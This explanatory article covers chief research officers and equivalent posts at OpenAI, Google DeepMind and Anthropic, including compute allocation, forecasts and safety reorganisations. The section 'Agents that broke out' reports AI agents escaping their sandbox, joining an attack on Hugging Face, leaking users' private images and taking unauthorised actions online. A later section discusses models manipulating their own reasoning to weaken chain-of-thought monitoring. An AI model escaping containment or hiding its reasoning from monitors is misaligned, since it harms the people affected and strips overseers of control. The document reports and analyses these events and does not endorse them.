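# The chief research officer and equivalent posts at frontier AI labs

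## What the title means, and Bob McGrew's time in it

A chief research officer runs a company's research organisation. At a frontier lab, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, the job covers the researchers, their projects and the computing power ("compute") the projects share. Two people have held the title at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT: Bob McGrew, who announced his departure in September 2024, and Mark Chen, who has held it since March 2025. Other large developers split the same work among chief scientists, chief technology officers and heads of research. The abbreviation "CRO" also stands for chief revenue officer, a post OpenAI (2026) gave to Dali Rajic in August 2026.

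### How a frontier lab runs its research

Labs train a model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a podcast interview of 17 June 2025, McGrew said that a big pre-training run takes up the whole of a lab's data centre for months. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves towards its users, which McGrew called a matter of personality. A newer kind of training produces reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer.

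One large run can tie up machines that many smaller experiments need, so someone has to decide which projects get them, who works on each, and when to abandon a line of work. Several executives share these decisions, and their duties overlap. The chief research officer manages the research organisation. A chief scientist sets the lab's long-term scientific direction and may also manage its researchers. A chief technology officer is usually responsible for engineering and the systems that models run on, though at some labs the post also covers research or products. A head of safety runs the teams that test models for dangerous behaviour and work on alignment, which means making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend.

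OpenAI's own description of the chief research officer's job, which Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update* quotes from the 2025 announcement, is to make sure the company "continues to push the frontier in capability and safety". On paper, then, the research chief has a safety duty too. How much that means depends on arrangements that a title does not reveal, and five questions bring them out for any such post:

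1. To whom does the holder report? A research chief who answers to the chief executive can take a dispute over priorities straight to the top.
2. Which staff does the holder manage? Some chief scientists direct hundreds of people and others only advise.
3. Who allots compute? A project without machines is not going anywhere, whatever the roadmap says.
4. Who decides on releases? The people who built a model may want it out sooner, or later, than those who sell it.
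5. Where do the safety teams sit? Inside the research organisation they are close to the models, but they answer to the executive whose projects they may need to slow down.

### McGrew's job

McGrew led engineering and product management at the data-analysis company Palantir for its first decade, according to the notes to Unsupervised Learning's December 2024 podcast interview, *Former Chief Research Officer of OpenAI Bob McGrew*. He joined OpenAI in January 2017, when it was a small non-profit, and worked on robotics.

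Published accounts disagree about McGrew's title, but news reports from the time establish that he was chief research officer. O'Brien (2024), in *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*, written for the Associated Press, and Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) both give that title. Sequoia's summary of its interview calls him a former chief technology officer. Wallstreetcn's translated transcript of the December interview, *Former OpenAI Chief Scientist* (2024), has the wrong title in its headline but the correct one in its text.

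McGrew was previously vice president of research, but it is harder to establish when he became chief research officer. In a message OpenAI published in November 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive, listed "Bob" among the leadership team without giving his title. The earliest firm evidence of the new title is from September 2024. The host of the December interview said McGrew had been chief research officer for six and a half years, but this is probably a slip, since it leaves little time for him to have been vice president.

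McGrew described the work as mostly about people. He told Sequoia that a research manager has to ask people to give up cherished projects, or to share credit for breakthroughs they could have reached alone. Researchers accept this, he said, only from a manager they trust to act in their interest. Academic habits made it harder, since researchers fought over the order of names on papers. For a while OpenAI listed itself as first author on some of them. It also gave researchers and engineers the same job title, "member of the technical staff", so that nobody with a doctorate would feel above writing data code. The Information, in an account of OpenAI's organisation chart, described few managers over the technical teams and 24 key decision-makers across the company.

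The chief scientists did something different. In the December interview, McGrew described Ilya Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, the first and second holders of that post, as people with ideas and vision who helped colleagues past hard problems and shaped the company's roadmap. It is much less clear how McGrew divided work with Mira Murati, chief technology officer from May 2022, or whether he reported to her or to Altman. After she left, OpenAI did not fill her post in the reshuffle of March 2025, as Heise's *All about global growth* noted, and Altman turned more of his attention to research and products, so some of her work probably involved connecting the two.

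McGrew's account of ChatGPT's launch gives the best view of how OpenAI handled releases and compute, though he may not yet have held the top research title. By November 2022 the company had already trained GPT-4, and it hoped to release a chat product once a model was good enough for staff to use every day. McGrew and his colleagues thought ChatGPT fell slightly short. John Schulman, the co-founder who led the team, wanted to release it anyway to learn from outside users, and the company launched it without a waiting list. McGrew would have counted a thousand users as a success. When demand overwhelmed the service, OpenAI lent it some of the research organisation's machines. By his account, OpenAI released ChatGPT because a team leader wanted to, and the product side could use research compute in an emergency.

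McGrew, who had come to OpenAI for robotics, described an earlier reallocation as more painful. After OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 convinced the company's leaders that scaling up worked, they closed exploratory projects, including the robotics and games teams, to concentrate on language models and other generative models.

At least part of the safety work had separate leaders. Sutskever, while chief scientist, led a safety team with Jan Leike, and both left in May 2024. O'Brien reported Leike's complaint that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that August of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks). He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing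 say over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. This is one former employee's view of the whole company, but what researchers can publish is closely related to any research chief's job.

### The departures of 25 September 2024

Murati announced on 25 September 2024 that she was leaving. Hours later, Altman announced that McGrew and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research who headed post-training, were leaving too. McGrew wrote that it was "time for me to take a break" (The Hill, *More OpenAI executives depart amid reports of for-profit restructuring*).

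Altman said the three had decided to leave "independently of each other and amicably", and that Murati's timing made it sensible to announce everything at once. He conceded that the abruptness was not natural. The announcement came at an awkward moment, when OpenAI was raising money at a reported valuation of $150 billion and planning to end its non-profit parent's control. Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, counted only three of the eleven founders still with the company, one of them on sabbatical. Hetzner also reported Kokotajlo's estimate that half of the safety staff had left within several months.

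In December, McGrew said he left because he had finished most of what he came to do and the job was tiring. He also said it was no coincidence that he announced his exit just after the release of o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, reported that release on 12 September, thirteen days before the announcement. McGrew's account is compatible with Altman's, and neither man tied the exit to the restructuring or to safety.

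Altman made Chen senior vice president of research, Matt Knight chief information security officer and Josh Achiam head of mission alignment, according to Silicon UK's *More OpenAI Exec Departures Amid Fundraising, Restructuring*. OpenAI later disbanded Achiam's team, whose task was to promote the company's aim that AGI should benefit everyone, and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. McGrew's old title went unused until 24 March 2025, when OpenAI gave it to Chen, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI expands COO's role as Altman focuses on research and products* (2025) reported. The gap was six months from the announcement, or about four if McGrew formally stayed chief research officer until November, as stated in the notes to Unsupervised Learning.

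### Three foundations, already in place

Since leaving, McGrew has argued that the basic ideas behind advanced AI are already known. He told Sequoia in June 2025 that someone looking back from 2035 would find three fundamental concepts: language models built on transformers (the neural-network design behind today's large language models), scaling up their pre-training, and reasoning. All three would also involve handling images, sound and video. He expected that scaling and refining these ideas would take a great deal of hard work, but that no new ideas would be as fundamental.

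Sequoia's headline ties McGrew's claim to AGI, but he is warier of the word. In December 2024 he had said that he found the concept hard to make sense of because he expected no clear turning point, only machines taking over more and more tasks while office life stays dull. His claim is better read as one about what it takes to keep making models more intelligent. He had already made a strong version of it that December, when he said that reasoning was the last fundamental challenge on the way to human-level intelligence and that what remained was scale.

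As evidence, McGrew recalled sitting with Sutskever, Dario Amodei (who later co-founded Anthropic) and the researcher Alec Radford in 2020, when GPT-3 was new and the roadmap seemed fairly obvious. They would scale pre-training up to GPT-4, add other kinds of input until a model could operate a computer, and let models use more computation on each answer. Two people worked on an early computer-use project. One later went to Anthropic, and the other stayed and developed OpenAI's version, Operator. Both companies released such products years later. McGrew reasons that if five years of rapid progress needed no idea that was missing in 2020, the next ten may not either.

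This argument has two weak points. People remember the parts of a roadmap that came true, and the categories are so broad that almost any advance can count as a refinement of "reasoning", which would make the forecast very hard to refute. McGrew's own history shows how hard it is to know when such a list is complete. He explained that reasoning mattered because people's thoughts mostly stay in their heads, so the training data contain conclusions without the thinking behind them, and a model had to discover for itself how to guide a chain of thought. OpenAI began to develop that idea in earnest only in 2021. An observer in 2020 who knew only the first two foundations could have declared the list complete and been wrong within a few years.

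The most likely fourth item is continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its training has ended. By 2026 it had drawn enough attention for The Transcript Desk to title an interview with Pachocki *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. That attention doesn't amount to a breakthrough, and McGrew's forecast stands for now, with nine years left to run.

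### The forecasts with nearer dates

McGrew argues that pre-training has diminishing returns because a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of the compute used to train it, so each equal gain requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. In December 2024 he put that factor at about 100 for a full generation, from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better algorithms might supply a factor of two or three. Even at three, hardware has to supply a factor of about 33, which means waiting years for new data centres. Reasoning offered a way to avoid that wait, because a model that thinks for hours instead of seconds can put some 10,000 times as much compute into an answer on machines the lab already owns.

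He therefore told Sequoia that 2025 would be the year of reasoning. By June this was already largely true, since Google, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek had all followed OpenAI within months. He also said that there was no wall, and he was right, since OpenAI has now reached GPT-6. Researchers dispute whether pre-training has become the less effective way to improve models, and Chen, for one, has argued that it still has plenty of room. McGrew expected progress in reasoning to slow as well, once labs had used up the easy gains. His example was tool use, which o1-preview lacked in September 2024 and its successor o3 had by April 2025. That slowdown had not arrived by 2026, when The Transcript Desk wrote of the "explosive growth of coding agents". McGrew had cautioned that, even with these agents, people would still have to design software and understand the code at a high level for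 another year or two. Of his forecasts, this now looks the most likely to prove wrong.

In June 2025 McGrew predicted that competition would push the price of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, down towards the cost of compute. Founders look at what a lawyer earns and imagine charging something similar for an AI lawyer, he said, but lawyers are expensive because they are scarce. Once a model can do the work, supply is practically unlimited and any rival can build on the same model. Profits would go to companies with network effects, a strong brand or economies of scale.

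OpenAI was already charging developers by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes, and so roughly by the computation used. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new o1 model thinks longer to give smarter answers* listed the September 2024 prices as $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview and $15 for the older GPT-4o. McGrew noted that text of GPT-3's quality had become a hundred times cheaper since that model's launch. OpenAI's later finances are consistent with his argument. The company lost an estimated $9 billion in 2025, as one might expect if customers can easily switch models, but the loss includes research and training costs. By August 2026 it had more than two million business customers, twice as many as a year earlier. None of these figures isolates the margin on an agent's work, so the prediction remains open.

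McGrew has put his own time into robotics as well as forecasting it. In December 2024 he admitted that his 2015 guess that robotics was five years away had been completely wrong. He then again predicted five years, with warehouses first and no date for homes. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Arda, a company he co-founded to automate factories, was raising $70 million at a $700 million valuation, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Former Research Chief Raises $70M to Automate Manufacturing With AI*.

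### What he has said about risk

McGrew has said little about AI's risks, and his most developed remarks concern computer security. He told Sequoia that AI makes attacks easier to mount, so threats multiply and defenders have to automate too. He has a stake in that conclusion because he is an investor in Outtake, which sells automated defence and counted OpenAI among its customers. He has also warned about unreliable agents, which can waste an hour of a user's time or, once they act in the world, lose the user's money. His rule of thumb is that improving reliability from 90% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times the compute and a year or two of work. He also thinks robot arms are too dangerous for homes with children.

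When the hosts of Unsupervised Learning asked which social effects of AI people should be discussing, McGrew chose agency. He said that intelligence will be everywhere and free, and that the scarce thing will be knowing which questions to ask and which projects to pursue. Loss of human control over AI did not come up in that interview or the Sequoia one. That is a thin public record for someone who helped run OpenAI's research during the year Sutskever and Leike left.

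## Mark Chen at OpenAI

Altman made Mark Chen chief research officer on 24 March 2025. In his notice, OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), Altman made Chen responsible for advancing both capability and safety, and told him to "tightly integrate research and product development" so that discoveries reached customers sooner. Chen still held the post on 30 September 2026, when MIT Technology Review published an interview with him, and nothing since suggests that he has left.

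In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (1 December 2025), Chen said that he went from MIT into high-frequency trading, where people hid their discoveries even from colleagues. After four or five years he was tired of it. He became interested in AI when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and he taught himself by reproducing a published system that played Atari games. He joined OpenAI in 2018, when it had about 20 people.

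### What Chen runs, and what Pachocki does

Chen told Core Memory that much of his job was setting the research organisation's priorities and answering for how they were carried out. The organisation then had about 500 people, in a company of thousands. He described the organisation's main branches in a June 2026 interview, Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook*. One branch does pre-training, and another does reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to reason with what it knows by rewarding it for good results. Alignment and post-training make up the rest.

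With Murati's old post empty, Chen probably reports to Altman, who announced his appointment. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, also has growing influence. By August 2026 he was getting involved at every level of the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

Chen and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, divide their work loosely. Chen credits Pachocki and Sutskever with the conviction behind reasoning models, when colleagues were asking why OpenAI should try something new if it had "a machine that works". That fits the usual split between the two posts. But the two men set priorities together, and outsiders confuse them. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) refers to Pachocki in its title, though the description fits Chen better. It is unclear how many researchers, if any, report to Pachocki.

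It is also unclear who makes the final decision on a release. In 2025 OpenAI told the newsletter Obsolete that it had put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group. The group's chair at the time, Sandhini Agarwal, left the company in July 2026. That September, OpenAI said only that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems" (Fortune, 2026). Chen certainly has some say, since he told Core Memory that OpenAI already had models internally that were as good as Google's new Gemini 3 and would release them soon.

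The instruction to tie research to products conflicts a little with Chen's view of the company. He told Core Memory that OpenAI is at its core a pure research company and that chasing profit is a trap, because whoever wins at research will easily create value. By July 2026, however, he was telling staff that OpenAI trained models much faster than before and released them sooner, roughly as Altman had asked.

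### Dividing the compute

Every one to two months, Chen and Pachocki review a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. OpenAI then allocates compute by rank, which also shows staff what the company cares about. Chen said the hardest part is telling a team that OpenAI cannot fund its project. Researchers try to get around him by making what he called backroom deals for GPUs, the chips that models run on.

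He also said that OpenAI uses more compute for exploration than for training the models it releases. He gave no figures, and he had a reason to stress the point because he was contrasting OpenAI with labs that copy their rivals. The claim is still plausible, since a final training run happens once and finding the recipe for it takes many attempts.

Three hundred projects among 500 people left fewer than two people per project, and by June 2026 Chen wanted to concentrate the work more. He told Latent Space that each branch now contributes perhaps three to five bets to the main roadmap. Those bets get large blocks of compute, and managers also get flexible pools to use on whatever they believe in or to adjust allocations they think Chen got wrong. He said the roadmap stays fairly stable, but the lab reconsiders the order of work and the resources behind it in each round of allocation. A junior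 researcher can still change the plan by presenting hard evidence.

### Why he expects scaling to continue

Chen bases his technical forecast on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors shrink as developers increase its size, data and compute. He told Latent Space that these laws have held across almost ten orders of magnitude and that he sees no reason for them to stop. He argued that people have declared pre-training dead many times, each time pointing to a real bottleneck that better engineering or a new research idea then removed.

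The record is impressive, but it does not show how much the next improvement will cost. McGrew estimated that each full generation of models takes about 100 times the compute of the last. By that estimate, ten orders of magnitude amount to five generations, and a sixth would need another hundredfold increase. The scaling laws could continue to hold even as further gains became too expensive. They also describe how well a model predicts its data, and better prediction translates less regularly into useful work.

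Chen conceded some of this. Reinforcement learning works best where an answer is either right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming, and less well in creative writing, where experts can disagree wildly about the same page. He expects steady progress, but he also spoke of an "evals crisis" in which the field is losing its best ways to measure that progress. Models have reached the top of the best-known tests, and a lab can raise its score on the others by training on very similar questions.

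### The automated AI researcher

OpenAI's most important project under Chen and Pachocki is an automated AI researcher, a system that carries out AI research with little or no human direction. They were already presenting it as the company's bigger bet in September 2025, on the a16z podcast *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025). A year later, Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), on OpenAI's website, put it first among three company priorities, ahead of spreading the benefits of science and growth and giving everyone a personal AGI. The plan is to build the system, use it to work on alignment, and find ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself.

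Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at research mathematics if it concentrated on that, but that it has chosen not to because automated AI research and automated alignment research seem more urgent. His reason is competitive as well as scientific, because he believes that automating research is the only way to stay at the frontier.

OpenAI published figures on its progress the same day. It counted 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work, Constantin reported. In mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, and several teams stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now did much of it. More than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention, Fortune reported, and researchers handed agents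 very little high-level planning.

Chen's own work, choosing what to pursue, is among the parts of research that OpenAI has automated least. He expects this to change. In June he told Latent Space that models were getting closer to producing more of the innovation themselves and would eventually do research from end to end.

### Safety moves under research

In the spring of 2026, Altman handed safety to Chen and security to Brockman, according to a report by The Information cited in Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. In July, Chen merged the safety teams with research. According to WIRED, which saw his memo to staff, the teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who received the new title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over from him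 on an interim basis, under Glaese.

Glaese reports to Chen, according to the Substack newsletter *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* (aidatumpoint). This is a thin source for an important fact, but the claim is consistent with Chen having written the memo and safety already reporting to him. Heidecke had probably reported directly to Chen, in which case the merger moved the head of safety systems one level further from the top. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the merger as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

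Critics object that safety staff can no longer act as an independent check. If Jain's team wants to delay a model, it has to persuade Glaese, who is also responsible for research, and then Chen, whose job is to advance the company's AI capabilities. Intelligibberish makes this point but wrongly adds that a "CRO" traditionally manages a company's downside exposure, which is the job of a chief risk officer.

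Chen wrote in the memo that the "demands on safety continue to increase" because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner. He also defended the merger in a statement to WIRED, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. His argument is partly persuasive, because when releases come quickly, a separate team that first sees a model near the end has little time to find problems and less to fix them. But a faster schedule is also when it matters most that someone has the authority to stop it, and Chen's reasoning in the memo does not provide for such a person. He has supported independence in another context, telling Latent Space that the people who create tests of a model should be separate from those who optimise it.

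The merger came amid several departures. Besides Heidecke and Agarwal, OpenAI had lost its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and its chief futurist, Josh Achiam, by mid-August. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. According to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied the report.

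### Agents that broke out

In July 2026, days after the merger became public, OpenAI discovered that thousands of AI agents it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Hundreds had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI shut the agents down on 20 July and stopped training for two weeks. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company later acknowledged dozens more incidents. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some the agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

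OpenAI announced new safeguards on 18 August. On 20 September another agent escaped its test environment and took unauthorised actions online. The company disclosed this on 25 September and paused training of its most advanced models, for the second time in under three months, until it had closed the gap and tested the fix.

MIT Technology Review interviewed Chen in London, apparently on the day of that disclosure, and published the interview on 30 September under the headline "We're not going to shoot ourselves in the foot". According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, Chen called the hacks accidents and rejected the idea that they proved OpenAI was not training safe models. He said the known escapes belonged to one cluster of activity in May and June, involving the same few models and the same flawed testing procedures, which OpenAI had since dropped. The remark that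 they happened on his watch seems to be the magazine's rather than Chen's.

The single-cluster explanation cannot account for the 20 September incident, which happened after the changes. OpenAI said in its defence that its new systems flagged the activity within 15 minutes. That is a real improvement in detection, but the agent still got out. Kahn also reported that Transluce, an independent research group, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. The incident OpenAI disclosed may therefore not have been the only one that weekend.

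Chen said OpenAI now treats training as insecure and monitors every training run, whereas it used to monitor only deployed models. Specialised language models read the agents' reasoning, and people review whatever they flag. He said the company has moved between 5% and 10% of its compute from training new models to safety work, especially monitoring. Moving compute is a clear use of the research chief's main power, but outsiders don't know the earlier share, so they can't tell how much safety work now gets in total.

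OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring models during training, according to a New York Times report relayed by *Media Monitor*. The report names Brockman among those executives, but it is unclear whether Chen was another. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI recognised a need to move faster on security, had slowed development, and had held back models that did not meet its safety bar. Divided responsibility may have contributed to the problem, because monitoring a model during training involves both safety and security, and since the spring Chen had been responsible for safety and Brockman for security. Chen told the magazine that the research and security teams now communicate more clearly and hand work over faster.

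### Chen and Pachocki on slowing down

Three weeks before Chen's interview appeared, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry set shared safety standards. He argued that governments should then make those standards mandatory, with outside auditors, public agencies or international bodies to enforce them.

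The essay also casts doubt on the safeguard that Chen stressed most. OpenAI tries to reward a reasoning model only for the outcome, without supervising its chain of thought, the steps it writes out on the way. This gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning, so a monitor can look for them there. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pre-training lets them do more without writing anything down. Pachocki thinks researchers may overcome these problems, partly by also monitoring a network's internal activity. Until they do, monitoring every run, as Chen promised, is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

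Chen said OpenAI would not choose to fall far behind the frontier, which he called a horrible strategy, and that it wanted to set a norm for the whole industry. He expected open-source models within six months to a year that were as capable as the agents behind the Hugging Face attack, which someone had deliberately made malicious, and said the world had to prepare for them.

The two men disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki also wants OpenAI at the frontier, and he calls the need for defences against other people's AI the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly. But he says this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own if necessary. Any lab can say that it must keep up because others will not stop, and if they all say it, none of them slows down. Pachocki's mandatory bars address that problem better than a norm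 that OpenAI sets while refusing to fall behind. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki went further in November and proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Chen also said that people need not resign themselves to some probability of risk to humanity. A shorter summary in *Media Monitor* uses the term "existential risk". He argued that OpenAI has control over the matter and will not deploy models that carry such a risk. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a promise about deployment would not have prevented the attack. Pachocki is less confident, and wrote that he was concerned that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence.

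### The October firings

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three probably worked below Chen, given the safety teams' place in the organization, but there is no public evidence that he took part in the decision.

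Five weeks later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work on site under agreed rules for talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing results. They are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, the alignment of its models, and the monitoring systems that Chen had relied on for much of his case.

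## The equivalent posts at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has a chief research officer. DeepMind divides the work among several executives and shares some of it with Google's management. Anthropic has a chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. In 2024 it also put him in charge of its main safety rules.

### Who runs research at Google DeepMind

Google created Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other big AI group, under Demis Hassabis as chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, then vice president of research, later became chief technology officer. In June 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also made him chief AI architect for all of Google and told him to get models into products faster. Kavukcuoglu then reported to both Hassabis and Pichai. At the end of 2025, his role was the closest DeepMind had to a chief research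 officer. All titles given here are from that date, and some may have changed since.

Jeff Dean was chief scientist of Google, a post that covers both DeepMind and the separate Google Research division, and he reported to Pichai. He was also a technical lead of Gemini, the company's main family of models, alongside Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research, and Noam Shazeer, who returned to Google in 2024. These three directed the technical work, and Kavukcuoglu was the executive overseeing it. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, was chief AGI scientist. His post concerns where the research is heading and how to make the result safe, and he did not run Gemini.

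Who allots compute is less clear. DeepMind trains its models on chips that Google also uses for its products and rents to cloud customers, so Google's top management has to divide the supply before DeepMind can allot its share. In December 2025 Pichai put Amin Vahdat in charge of AI infrastructure, reporting directly to him. Kavukcuoglu probably has the most say over how much of DeepMind's share goes to Gemini. But his control is likely weaker than Chen's at OpenAI, which doesn't have to run a search engine on the same chips.

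Committees do much of the safety work. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) describes DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, which analyses risks and recommends safeguards. It works with a Responsibility and Safety Council, then chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director. Under the Frontier Safety Framework, the lab's rules for dangerous capabilities, staff draw up a response plan when a model comes close to such a capability, and bodies such as these councils review and approve the plan. On paper, the executive in charge of Gemini does not approve its safeguards alone. The technical safety teams are inside DeepMind, close to the people who build the models. It is unclear who makes the final decision on a release, though Hassabis and Pichai could presumably overrule anyone below them.

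### Legg's forecast, and what he and Kavukcuoglu say about risk

On 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He had explained on DeepMind's podcast in December 2025 that Minimal AGI can do at least the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Full AGI would also match the most exceptional human achievements, such as a new theory in physics.

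Legg has long made a similar forecast. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that his forecast for human-level AI had a mean of 2028, with 2025 as the most likely year. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Few forecasts in this field have changed so little over 15 years. The forecasts are not exactly comparable, though, because "human-level" could mean more than "minimal", and adopting the lower bar as the date approaches makes a forecast more likely to come true. Legg's latest estimate leaves about 13 months. The definition depends on a model's weakest ordinary skills, so exceptional results in mathematics will not settle whether he was right.

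He has also long worried about the consequences. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century. He put the chance that badly built AI would cause human extinction at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and added that nobody had a good estimate. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

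He described a technical remedy to Patel. A safe system would need a good model of the world, a good understanding of human ethics, and reliable reasoning to apply that understanding to its choices. The weak point is motivation, since a system can understand ethics and still not act on it.

Kavukcuoglu seems to have said much less in public about risk. When he and Hassabis announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, they called it Google's most secure model yet and described its safety tests. The clearest evidence on pace is that Pichai gave him the job of bringing models to users sooner.

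### Kaplan's two posts

Kaplan is a physicist who helped establish the scaling laws on which Chen now bases his forecast. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jared Kaplan*, he also worked on GPT-3 and Codex, OpenAI's programming model, before he co-founded Anthropic.

Kaplan shares responsibility for research with others. In October 2025, TechCrunch reported that Rahul Patil had become chief technology officer, overseeing compute and infrastructure, while his predecessor, Sam McCandlish, became chief architect and worked on pre-training. Both reported to Daniela Amodei, the president. Kaplan therefore doesn't oversee compute, and may not run the largest training projects either. He probably reports to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. It is unclear how many researchers he manages, or who decides when two projects need the same chips.

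His second post is better documented. In October 2024 Anthropic made him Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. He probably still holds the post, since *Jared Kaplan* lists it as current and no successor is known. But the current policy describes the officer's duties without naming anyone, and in December 2026 Kaplan signed an essay only as co-founder and chief science officer.

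### What the officer may decide

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, and makes sure the policy gets enough resources. The officer also receives reports of violations and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report on its models. Staff draft it for the chief executive and the officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The policy's procedures do not cover what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree.

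The board and the trust have to approve the report themselves when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on a "marginal risk" argument, which holds that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The rule puts an outside check where a company is most tempted to excuse itself. However, since the officer interprets the policy, the officer apparently also judges whether the argument played a major role.

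The officer's judgment has mattered more since February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. Kaplan defended the change to Time that month, saying it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models.

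Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, counts the rewrite among Anthropic's failures because it abandons the promise to slow or stop when the company cannot show that the risk is under control. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out that criticism in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, along with Dario Amodei's reply that the company needed the flexibility. Amodei has a point, since a promise to stop regardless of competitors might have collapsed the first time it became expensive. But Calvin does too, because a flexible rule is only as strict as the people who apply it, in this case the chief executive and very likely the chief science officer.

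### One person with both duties

The argument for combining the posts is mostly about knowledge and authority. Someone who understands how models improve can see which dangerous abilities the next one may have and start work on safeguards in time. The chief executive can quietly overrule a junior safety manager who objects to a launch, but overruling Kaplan, a co-founder, would cause a serious rift at the top of the company. Chen made a similar argument for putting OpenAI's safety teams under research.

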